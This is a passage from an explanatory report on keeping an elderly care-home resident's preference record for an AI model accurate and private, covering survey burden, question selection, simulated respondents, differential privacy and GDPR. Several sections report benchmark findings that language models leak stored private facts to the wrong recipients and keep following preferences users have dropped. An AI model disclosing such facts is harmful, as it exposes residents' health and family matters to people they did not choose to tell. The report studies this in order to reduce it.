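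Other experiments are inconclusive. Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, paid 411 adults to answer 15 or 25 questions, two or four times a day, for four weeks. Participants completed 84% of the questionnaires, and neither length nor frequency significantly affected completion. But completion doesn't show how people felt about being asked. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers questioned people with chronic pain three, six or twelve times a day for two weeks. Those questioned more often found it more burdensome. People with chronic pain are probably a better guide to a care home than healthy students are.

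Over longer periods, the main problem is that people drop out. Prochnow, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion*, followed 246 young adults who had agreed to answer questions for a year, about twelve times a day on four days of every fortnight. They could earn up to $1,260, and the researchers had already excluded anyone who answered too few questions in a trial round. Participants completed 77% of the questionnaires on average, but only 123 stayed for the full year. The kidney study also lost most of its participants, in little more than a week.

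Participants were less likely to respond after a short night's sleep or when they had recently reported more stress, so the missing answers were not a random selection. If Mrs Pryce answers only on her good days, her record will describe only what she wants on those days. Staff should therefore note when she declines a conversation and how she seemed at the time.

Careless answers also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose Mrs Pryce gets bored and answers one question in five at random between two options. Her noise rate rises from the 15% assumed earlier to

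0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22

At that rate, the ten-question test gives a false alarm 16% of the time instead of 5%. Each false alarm leads to another conversation, which adds to the boredom.

Repeated questions can also shift the answers of people who pay attention. Stone and colleagues review studies in which people reported more negative feelings at the first assessment than later, for no apparent reason. In other research, people gradually became stricter about what counted as anxiety as they answered an anxiety questionnaire. A home that compares residents' first month with their second might wrongly conclude that the assistant had made them happier. This is another reason to treat the first conversation as practice.

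The safest way for a care home to ask less of people's time is to keep each conversation short, since these experiments give no evidence that longer ones produce better answers. The evidence on frequency is more mixed, and it concerns several questionnaires a day, far more than Mrs Pryce's schedule requires. It would become relevant if the home let the assistant ask her a question every time it spoke.

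### Small panels and full studies

Staff can ask only a few people the questions about the assistant in general, such as whether residents understand what it is for.

van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025), in *Welzijn.AI*, describe the choice this involves. Welzijn.AI is a Dutch project to build a voice-controlled chatbot that asks older people about their mobility, pain, mood and daily activities. Its developers wanted quick, small evaluations, because they expected to need many rounds. Research standards favour large and varied samples, written protocols, data management plans and ethical review, which are hard to repeat for every change to a design.

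The researchers chose small panels, interviewing six experts, holding a design session with four people and showing a mock-up of the app to 20 older people with an average age of 83. Everyone gave verbal consent and could withdraw. The researchers collected no sensitive or identifying information, and there was no separate ethical review. To rank possible features quickly, each person in the design session divided an imaginary hundred dollars among them. The two people who represented informal carers disagreed about whether the system should periodically ask users to renew their consent.

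A panel like this can reveal that people disagree, but it can't show how common each view is. If one resident in ten has trouble hearing the assistant, a random panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), so staff will probably learn of the problem if panel members speak up. But if half the panel dislikes the assistant's voice, the margin of error is about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Real panels also aren't random, because they include only people who are willing and well enough to take part.

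This suggests using panels to find problems and test wording, and saving larger studies for decisions that depend on a number or would be hard to reverse. If five residents misunderstand a question about privacy, staff can rewrite it before the other 35 hear it. The home should also change the panel's members from time to time. Otherwise a few cooperative residents will answer most of the questions, and the assistant will gradually come to suit them.

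### Choosing questions by their future use

A panel can't tell staff what Mrs Pryce wants, so staff still have to choose which questions to ask her. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose them. The paper studies web agents, which are AI systems that carry out online tasks such as booking travel and may serve the same user for months.

Such an agent can usually finish the task in hand without knowing everything about the user. Many methods ask a question only if the answer would improve the current task by more than the question costs. Wang and colleagues count the benefit to all the tasks still to come. For an unknown preference m, they define

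value of asking = expected total of ΔU(m) over future tasks − C(m)

Here ΔU(m) is the improvement in one task from knowing m, and it is zero for tasks to which m is irrelevant. The cost, C(m), combines two things:

C(m) = λ × effort of answering + β × disclosure risk

Disclosure risk is the expected harm to a person from revealing a piece of information. The weights λ and β set how much effort and risk count against better results. The user takes on the effort and risk once, while the answer improves results each time the agent uses it.

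Suppose asking a question reduces utility by 0.15 and the answer increases it by 0.05 on each relevant task. An agent that considers only the current task calculates a net loss of 0.10 and doesn't ask. The same happens at the next task. Over four tasks, however, the answer would add 0.20, so asking once would have produced a net gain of 0.05.

Wang and colleagues state this as a proposition. If the gain from knowing a preference is smaller than the burden of asking about it at every task, an agent that considers only the current task will never ask, however many tasks follow. An agent that takes future uses into account will ask whenever the total gain exceeds the burden. If every use brings the same gain g and the burden of asking is C, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of uses exceeds C/g, which is three in the example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition follows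 directly from the definitions. It is useful for identifying the preferences that an agent will miss if it considers one task at a time.

Mrs Pryce might have such a preference about whether the assistant reads out Helen's messages immediately or waits until after supper. The choice hardly matters on any one evening, but Helen writes most evenings, so the assistant would use Mrs Pryce's answer more than three times within a week.

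To estimate the value of a question, the agent lists what it doesn't know about the user and estimates how often each type of task will recur. For each unknown preference, it works through sample tasks with and without the answer, averages the improvement over the answers the user might give, and multiplies by the expected number of uses. It then subtracts the burden on the user and asks the question with the highest remaining value per unit of effort. It recalculates after every answer, because one answer can make another question redundant, and stops when no remaining question is worth the burden or it has reached its limit for that interaction.

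Wang and colleagues tested the method on 180 simulated users. Each user had 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at the start. Net utility in the table is the total quality of ten tasks minus a penalty for asking questions.

| How the agent chooses questions | Questions per user | Quality of tasks | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asks about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
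| Asks what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Values each question by the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Values each question by future use | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal planner that knows the answers and the future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything produced better results on the tasks, but the burden of answering left users worse off than if the agent had asked nothing. The language model's own ranking also did worse than asking nothing, partly because it led the agent to ask about details that affected no task, such as favourite colour. Removing the method's penalty for asking questions led the agent to ask 1.79 times as many, which slightly improved task results but reduced net utility by 0.26.

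The future-use method's advantage over the current-task method was small after ten tasks, at 0.09, and narrowly missed statistical significance. It was clearer over twenty tasks. By then, about a third of the preferences that were worth asking about, and not too burdensome to ask about, were ones that no single task would justify asking about. The current-task method learned 5.1% of these and the future-use method learned 80.3%. Among users who had such preferences, net utility was 0.26 higher with the future-use method.

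Trying to learn all of these preferences would be a mistake. The ideal planner learned only 44.9% of them and still gained more from them than the proposed method did, so the proposed method asked some questions that weren't worth asking. The planner also never needed to ask about any of these preferences before a task first called for it. Staff can therefore wait until Helen's next message arrives to ask Mrs Pryce about messages, as long as they also take later messages into account when deciding whether to ask.

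The simulated users always gave exact answers and never became irritated. The researchers decided how much of a burden questions were and computed the quality of each task from a hidden profile. Nobody has such figures for a real resident, and if a home set λ lower, more questions would be worth asking. The size of the benefit from counting future uses depends on those numbers, though the case for counting them does not.

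But Wang and colleagues point out that a question that exceeds the budget for each interaction can never be asked, however valuable the answer. In the care home, a ten-minute limit could permanently rule out a conversation about what Mrs Pryce wants if she becomes seriously ill. They suggest letting unused budget accumulate, and staff could do the same by skipping a few minor checks to make time for a long talk.

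The formula measures a question's value by how much the answer would improve tasks the assistant already performs, so it leaves out the value of learning that Mrs Pryce would rather the assistant stopped doing one of them. Each scheduled conversation should leave room for an open question, such as whether anything about the assistant bothers her.

### When the answer goes out of date

The method assumes that an answer stays valid once the agent has stored it. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters a great deal for a stakeholder model. Take the same example, but suppose the preference lapses after two of the four uses:

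2 × 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.05

The question is no longer worth asking, even assuming that an outdated answer does no more harm than no answer. If the agent keeps following the old preference and each mistake reduces the benefit by 0.05, the last two uses cancel the benefit of the first two, and the user loses the full 0.15.

Staff won't usually know in advance when a preference will lapse, but they can estimate how likely it is to last. Let s be the chance that it survives from one use to the next. The expected value of asking, with the first use straight away, is then

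0.05 × (1 + s + s² + s³) − 0.15

This is positive only if s is above about 0.81. If one relevant change happens every 23 weeks, as assumed earlier, s is about 0.96 for a preference used weekly and 0.84 for one used every four weeks. Asking gains about 0.04 in the weekly case but only 0.007 in the four-week case. For a preference used every six weeks, s falls to 0.77, so asking isn't worthwhile.

So staff should ask first about lasting preferences that they use often. If they expect a preference to change soon, or seldom need it, they can leave it out of the record and ask when it comes up, if the answer matters enough then. For example, if Mrs Pryce is having a hip operation in March, there is little point in asking her in January to plan her summer outings.

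### Asking a different sample each month

A company that ran the same assistant in 300 homes of this size would serve 12,000 residents. It would want to track shifts in opinion on matters that affect all of them, such as how the assistant should introduce itself to new residents. Asking everyone every month would take 144,000 interviews a year. With a rotating sample, the company could instead ask 1,000 residents each month, chosen at random from those it hadn't yet asked that year. Each person would answer once a year, and the company would still get a reading every month.

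If about half the residents favour some option, the margin of error for one month is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. A comparison of two months involves the sampling error of both, so the difference must be larger before it counts as evidence of change:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

If support is 50% in March and 53% in April, the difference could easily be chance, because it is below the 4.4-point threshold. The company would detect a real shift of 4.4 points only about half the time, and a shift of about 6.3 points 80% of the time. Even if support never changed, one monthly comparison in 20 would cross the threshold. Combining three months of responses lowers the threshold to 2.5 points, but the company then learns of changes later.

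These margins cover only the error that comes from choosing people at random. If 230 of the 1,000 don't answer, and support for the option is 20 points lower among them than among the other 770, the result will be 4.6 points too high. A larger sample wouldn't correct this. The company would have to find out why people hadn't answered, perhaps by sending someone to talk to a few of them.

Results for small groups are also much less precise. If 5% of residents are deaf, a typical month's sample includes about 50 of them, with a margin of about 14 points. The company could wait a year, until it had asked about 600 deaf residents, or it could include more of them each month, which would put more of the burden on them.

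A rotating sample also reveals very little about individuals. A resident who changes her mind waits six months on average before anyone asks her. Staff then have only her new answer and one from a year ago, which is too little to tell a real change from noise. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a tenth of residents switch from yes to no and another tenth from no to yes, the overall result stays the same even though 2,400 people now want something different.

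The company could ask 100 of each month's sample the same question again two weeks later. This would add a tenth to the burden and show how often people's answers vary over a short period, but it still wouldn't show which of the other residents had changed. Rotation is therefore suitable for setting new residents' defaults, but Mrs Pryce's record must be based on her own answers. Rotation would hardly work within her home, since a twelfth of its forty residents is three or four people.

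### Letting a language model answer in a person's place

A more radical way to reduce the burden on people is to question simulations of them instead. Researchers give a language model what they know about someone and have it answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin or a simulated respondent.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites this figure. A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and draws on people's answers to other survey questions as well as the interviews. These simulations matched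 72.8% of answers exactly, while participants repeated 79.5% of their own, which raises the ratio to about 92%.

Some of that accuracy takes no knowledge of the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, and simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and education were right 60.4% of the time. The detailed information therefore added about 12 points. But in five economic games involving real money, the detailed simulations predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. If this holds in a care home, a simulation might be better at predicting what Mrs Pryce would say about independence than whether she would ring for help.

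A first interview could be much shorter than two hours if it is used only to predict answers to general survey questions. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript from their two-hour interviews, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The participants had answered the survey soon after the interview, so the study doesn't show how well a simulation works a year later. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, come closer to testing this. They used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. They built simulations of 500 people from answers given before 2023, then predicted those people's later answers to the panel's core surveys. The best version was right 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model given no information about the person. The accuracy was lower than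 in Park's study, but not necessarily because of the passing of time, since the questions and background information also differed.

The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers. This is a serious weakness if they are used in a care home. If 38 residents want the night nurse to look in on them and two don't, a simulation that predicts yes for everyone is 95% accurate but wrong about the two who need a different rule.

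A deeper objection is that a simulated person doesn't change when the real one does. The simulation's answers come from the stored record and the language model, and neither will change if Mrs Pryce gradually loses confidence on her feet and tells nobody. Staff who question the simulation in September will get answers based on what she said in March, and will take them as evidence that the March record is still right.

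Telling the simulation what has happened may not keep it current. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested a similar approach. They had four models predict the answers of people who had been surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date of a survey, the state of the pandemic or recent events. For three of the models, accuracy varied by half a percentage point or less. The fourth did worse when given past dates or invented events. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this didn't help them predict the answers.

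That experiment used public events, and a model might learn more from a personal event such as a fall. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recommends building simulations from household panels that have followed people for years, since these record how the same person's opinions shift as their life changes. A model trained on many such cases could better guess what Mrs Pryce wants after a fall. The guess would still be based on what people like her usually want, so the system would still have reason to ask her soon.

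Simulations are more promising for groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, the model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The company with 12,000 residents could test a questionnaire on simulated residents before sending it to real ones. Jia and colleagues recommend this kind of use, particularly for finding questions that need checking with real people. The company would still need its monthly sample to find out whether opinions had changed.

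If staff do keep a simulated answer in Mrs Pryce's record, they should note in the source field that a model produced it. They should date it to the last time she told them something, because the answer contains no newer information from her.

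## Protecting privacy when people are assessed repeatedly

Every check that keeps Mrs Pryce's record accurate also makes it longer. A stranger would learn little from one answer, such as that her daughter Helen need only hear about emergencies. After two years, the record contains dozens of answers, with dates, reasons and the names of whoever was in the room. A reader could guess her religion from what she eats and when she asks for quiet, her health from the events that prompted each review, and how she gets on with Helen from how the rules about Helen have changed.

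### What a dated record reveals

The date of a change can reveal more than the change itself. Suppose that for eighteen months Mrs Pryce wanted Helen to know everything, then decided Helen should hear only about emergencies in the same week that she asked the assistant to stop reading hospital letters aloud. Neither entry mentions an illness, but anyone who sees both dates will suspect one. A record of only her current wishes wouldn't reveal this.

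Commercial assistants already keep records of this kind. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who donated their data. Only 4% of the entries followed a detectable request to remember something. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. Seven percent contained data that EU law treats as specially sensitive, most often about health, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample.

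Entries can also reveal something together that none of them reveals alone. Mrs Pryce asks the assistant to remind her about a taxi on the 14th. Another day she mentions that the taxi is for Ward 6, and later the assistant reads her a leaflet that describes Ward 6 as the cancer day unit. If she then asks it to tell Helen that lunch on the 14th is cancelled, it may give the reason and reveal that she is going to the cancer unit.

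Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 invented cases like this and tested six memory systems on them. The model that wrote the replies had instructions not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. Depending on the memory system, it still stated the whole sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it had the full history, it did so in 22.9% of cases. The model was small, so these rates may not apply to the assistants most people use.

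A staff member who checked each of Mrs Pryce's entries on the day it was made would have found nothing to remove. The formula for choosing questions counts disclosure risk once, when the person answers, but later answers can give an old one new meaning and raise its risk.

### When a flow of information is wrong

Mrs Pryce wants the night nurse to know things that she doesn't want Helen to know, so sorting her information into private and public makes little sense. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information is gathered and passed on in ways that fit the norms of the setting. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), Zimmer distinguished norms of appropriateness, about what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, about where the information may go next. For example, it is appropriate for a patient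 to discuss her physical condition with her doctor, but not for the doctor to know her salary.

Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes information flows by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared). Suppose Mrs Pryce tells a carer, in confidence, that Helen should hear only about emergencies because Helen takes over. The carer can pass the rule to the nurse, who has to follow it. But if the assistant repeats the reason to Helen, it changes the recipient and breaks the confidence, even if the information is true and Helen is family and means well.

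Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If the assistant told Helen about every cold last winter and now says it can't discuss her mother's health, Helen will realise something has changed. The home could have the assistant tell every relative from the start that it passes on only what residents have agreed to, and that relatives can always ask the resident. Mrs Pryce can then decide whether and how to tell Helen about the new rule.

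When information is stored, a flow that suited everyone in March may be wrong by September, because Mrs Pryce has changed her mind or Helen now shares a house with a cousin who reads her messages. The theory also relies on norms that people already recognise, and few exist for an assistant that listens in a bedroom. The theory can help staff notice that a recipient or a purpose has changed, but they still have to ask Mrs Pryce whether she minds.

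*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected judgements about sharing information more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Anonymisation is hard to achieve in a care home, where people would still recognise Mrs Pryce from a note that left out her name but described an 84-year-old with a daughter called Helen.

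### How often assistants share stored facts in the wrong place

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of how well language models respect these boundaries. The researchers gave models stored memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts each, and asked them to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, an employer or a doctor. GPT-5, also one of the models tested, labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They ran every task five times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

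| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

One message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Leaks built up with use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. The 25% in the table comes from running those forty tasks five times. Leaks also increased as the researchers added more facts that didn't belong in the message.

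Counting a single slip in many attempts makes the percentages high, but it suits an assistant that writes to the same person for years. If a fact has probability p of leaking in each message, and messages are independent, the chance that it has leaked after n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Helen gets 300 replies a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing what her mother said about the will, Helen has a 26% chance of finding out within the year.

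Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, studied a milder fault, in which a memory from one part of a user's life intrudes on the answer to an unrelated question from the same user. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Everyday rates should be lower, because the researchers had searched for cases that caused failures and counted a case as failed if one of three answers went wrong. Anyone visiting Mrs Pryce could learn something about her from such an intrusion, even though she would already know it herself.

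Newer models have replaced most of those tested in the two studies. Results varied between models, which suggests that a home should test the one it uses, and again after updates. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how extra training meant to make a model more helpful can also make it add stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Simple fixes tend to make the assistant less useful. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

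### Protecting a personal record

A home can store Mrs Pryce's record on the unit in her bedroom instead of on the supplier's servers. A break-in at the supplier then wouldn't expose the record, and the supplier couldn't use it for anything else. But if the language model runs elsewhere, the unit has to send the model part of the record with each request, and a backup brings back some of the original risk. Local storage also doesn't prevent the wrong replies just described, because an assistant can misuse a record wherever it is stored.

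Separating the record by context deals with those replies more directly. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories under headings such as health, family and finance before showing them to the model. On the *PersistBench* cases, this reduced intrusions from about 56% by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, and the models used helpful memories slightly more reliably. The method is easy to apply, but the improvement is modest, probably because the model still receives every memory, only in a different layout.

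A stricter method keeps some entries away from the model altogether. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each stored fact F its audience, meaning everyone who was in the conversation when the system recorded it. Before the assistant replies, the system works out the set V of people who will see the reply, and lets the model read the fact only if

V ⊆ audience(F)

The system uses a private fact only if everyone who will see the reply was present when the fact was shared. If Mrs Pryce told the assistant about the will when they were alone, it can use that fact when she is alone with it again, but not when Helen writes or when Helen and her mother are in the room together. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. No forbidden fact reached the model in any of 79 invented scenarios, though Liu points out that this follows from the design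 and doesn't measure how well the system resists real attacks.

The rule needs adapting for a care home. If the nurse is absent when Mrs Pryce tells the assistant that she slipped in the bathroom, the rule would stop the assistant from telling the nurse, who most needs to know. Staff would have to add an exception for falls and refused tablets and tell residents about it in advance. The rule also works only if the system knows who is listening, and it may not know if the bedroom door is open. Another limit is that the rule checks each fact separately. If Helen was present for each of the three remarks about the taxi and Ward 6, the rule lets the assistant use all three when it writes to her, and the assistant might draw a conclusion from them that she hadn't.

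Expiry dates limit how much any leak can reveal. What Mrs Pryce said about a quarrel with Helen could lapse after three months unless she wants it kept. But if the rule for getting up at night lapsed unnoticed, the assistant would go back to a default that might not suit her. Staff should have to renew or replace safety entries like this one before they expire, but can let most others lapse automatically.

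Mrs Pryce should also be able to find out what the record contains and have it corrected or deleted. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of ChatGPT's entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, so about one in six were not, and users can't correct an entry they don't know about. In the care home, someone could read the record to her in private, after asking the open questions that a fair check requires.

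Deletion is hard to do reliably. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants whose memory several people share, in settings that include hospitals and households. In some cases, a relative is allowed to know appointment times but not test results. Others check whether anyone can recover a fact after a user has asked the assistant to forget it. None of the methods tested could give useful answers to people entitled to them, withhold information from everyone else and forget reliably, all at once. The test also covers only what the assistant reveals in conversation. An assistant can pass while the fact still exists in a database, a backup or an old summary. A home therefore needs a list of every place where entries end up, including the notes that nurses copy from the screen, although deleting an entry can't undo what Helen has already read.

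### Adding noise to answers about a group

When the company with 300 homes asks questions to set defaults for new residents, it doesn't need to know any one person's answer, so it can also collect deliberately unreliable answers.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from what a system releases. In the local version, each person's device adds randomness before the answer leaves it. The strength of the protection depends on a number ε, the privacy parameter. For any two true answers a person might have, and any report the device might send,

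P(report | first answer) ≤ e^ε × P(report | second answer)

A small ε means that the report would be almost as likely whichever answer was true.

Randomised response achieves this for a yes-or-no question. The device reports the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it reports truthfully 73% of the time and lies 27% of the time. A resident whose device reports "yes" can credibly say that her real answer was no.

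The company can still estimate the overall result, because it knows how often devices lie. If a share R of reports are "yes", then

true share ≈ (R − 0.269) / 0.462

so 60% of reports saying "yes" implies that about 72% of residents meant it. This makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 residents a month, the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 6.7 percentage points, and restoring the old margin would take nearly 4,700 people. In a single home, noise alone would give a margin of about 30 points even if all forty residents answered.

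### When devices report again and again

Privacy protection weakens when a resident's answer stays the same and her device adds fresh noise every month, because an observer can guess her answer from the majority of her reports. This guess is right 73% of the time with one report, 82% with three, and about 95% with eleven. In less than a year, the company could correctly infer nearly everyone's answer. It could split a total ε of 1 across eleven reports, but each would then be truthful only 52% of the time, and the margin of error for 1,000 people would be 68 points.

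A simple remedy is for the device to draw one randomised answer and repeat it until the true answer changes. Eleven identical reports then reveal no more than one. But when the resident changes her mind, the device draws again, and her report flips 61% of the time. It never flips otherwise, so an observer who sees a flip knows that she has changed her mind, and roughly when. In a record of values, that may be the most sensitive fact. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018) note in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* that Google used a form of this technique, and that it blocks the obvious attack but doesn't stop the formal privacy loss from growing with each report.

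One method relies on the fact that opinion across a population usually changes slowly, so most new reports are unnecessary. The company keeps one public estimate. In each period, every device compares its owner's recent data with the data from the last update, and sends a noisy vote on whether the estimate needs updating. A device that finds a large difference votes for an update in every period, while one that finds a small difference does so only occasionally. If enough devices vote for an update, all of them send new randomised answers and the company updates the estimate. Each device also limits how many of its messages can depend on its owner's data, and sends pure noise after reaching that limit. People therefore give up privacy mainly when the population changes, however often the company checks.

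The privacy guarantee always holds, but accuracy depends on conditions. For a population that changes together, keeping the error to at most α requires, ignoring some logarithmic factors, about 1/α² observations per person per period and fewer than εα√n changes in total among n people. With 12,000 residents, ε = 1 and an error of five points, this is about 400 observations per person per period and no more than five changes. The method could track how often residents interrupt the assistant, but not their answers to a repeated question, because nobody will answer it 400 times. With forty residents, the formula allows no changes.

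None of this helps the assistant serve Mrs Pryce. At ε = 1, it would have the wrong rule about relatives for about eleven of the forty residents. Making a report right 99% of the time would take an ε of 4.6, but the report would then be 99 times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so it would hide very little. Differential privacy makes the output depend very little on any one person, but a personal assistant's behaviour has to depend heavily on the person it serves to be useful.

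### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers much of what a stakeholder model contains. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits organisations from processing health data, data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and some other kinds of data, unless an exception applies. One exception applies when the person has explicitly consented to the processing for one or more specified purposes. Another covers health or social care provided by people bound to secrecy. A care home may not need consent for everything its nurses use, but it should take legal advice before relying on the care exception for what an assistant stores about religion or family quarrels.

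The prohibition also covers beliefs that a reader could infer. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in Case C-184/20 that publishing the names of people's partners online counted as processing sensitive data, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* adds that an organisation handling such data needs a lawful basis under both Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and Article 9.

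A note such as "Fish on Fridays, no visitors during Mass" reveals a person's religion, even if nobody has entered it explicitly. The same reasoning would probably apply to a belief that software had inferred from the person's behaviour and stored as a numerical weight. A more general note, such as "Values independence", probably doesn't reveal a philosophical belief.

Under Article 7, quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), an organisation that relies on consent must tell people beforehand that they can withdraw it, and must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A court judging whether consent was free must consider whether the organisation made a service conditional on consent to the use of data the service didn't need. If Mrs Pryce could have medicine reminders only by agreeing to let the assistant store her conversations, her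 consent might not be valid. A person should ask for her consent instead of the assistant, because she now says yes to most of what the assistant suggests.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the home must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It would therefore need a separate justification before sharing Mrs Pryce's answers to train the supplier's next model. It may keep her answers in a form that identifies her only for as long as the purpose requires. The law doesn't specify a number of months, so the home must choose a period and defend it. Articles 15 to 17 give her the right to a copy of her data, to have errors corrected and, with exceptions, to have the data erased.

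These rules may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

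### Keeping enough history to notice a change

Retention limits and expiry dates conflict with the record's purpose, because staff can recognise a change only by comparing new answers with old ones. The ten-question test misses far more changes when staff have only one earlier answer to each question, and it can't work without any earlier answers.

One response is to keep less information about each answer. The test needs her usual answer to each question and roughly how often she departs from it. Once staff have established these, they could delete the transcripts and daily scores, and round the dates to the month. They would lose her reasons, which help distinguish a change of mind from the effect of a new tablet. They should still keep the note of who was with her when she answered.

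Staff can also keep answers from fewer rounds. In Joseph and colleagues' method, each message uses a person's data from at most two periods: the current one and the one when the estimate was last updated. A home could likewise keep the last confirmed baseline and the latest answers, and delete everything in between. Keeping the baseline rather than the previous round helps staff notice gradual change. Suppose a different one of Mrs Pryce's ten answers changes for good in each round. Only one answer will differ from the previous round, and staff will put that down to chance, but by the fourth round four will differ from the baseline, which is enough to prompt a conversation.

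The home could keep the old answers in a separate file that only the member of staff doing the review can open, and give the assistant only the current rules. The assistant then couldn't tell Helen about last year's quarrel, though someone could still steal the file or demand to see it. The home would also have to tell Mrs Pryce that it keeps the file to detect changes, and set a date for deleting it. Alternatively, she could keep the only copy on paper and bring it to each review, provided she can store it where Helen won't come across it.

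If she still asks the home to delete the history, staff should do so unless the home is legally required to keep it. Before she decides, they should explain that they would be starting again from a single round of answers, and that by the earlier calculation the best interval between checks on what Helen may hear would shorten from about eight weeks to between four and five. She may well prefer more frequent questions to having a file.

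## Revising the model when someone has changed

Once staff are satisfied that Mrs Pryce has changed her mind, they still have to get the assistant to act on the change. Adding the new answer to her record may not be enough, because language models that can read a person's whole history often keep following a preference the person has dropped.

### Why assistants keep using the old preference

Li and colleagues collected their thirteen weeks of human ratings to help build *HorizonBench*, which tests AI models on 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month conversation history of about 4,300 turns. One user, for example, likes an assistant that answers with probing questions, but comes to prefer direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She tells the assistant about the job without saying that her preference has changed, though her later conversations may show it. The model must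 then pick the best of five replies that differ only in the preference they suit. Where a preference has changed, one of the replies suits the old preference.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history.

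If a model's mistakes were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, a quarter of them would be the outdated reply. The actual share averaged 29.2% and exceeded a quarter for all 25 models. Every model was also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Both differences are small, and the models did poorly on unchanged preferences too, so failing to update explains only part of their errors.

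Memory tools didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% with the full history to between 40% and 42% with only the ten turns most similar to the question. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. This makes sense because a conversation about a new job shares few words with a question about how someone likes to receive advice. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a tool that writes and stores memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% with the full history.

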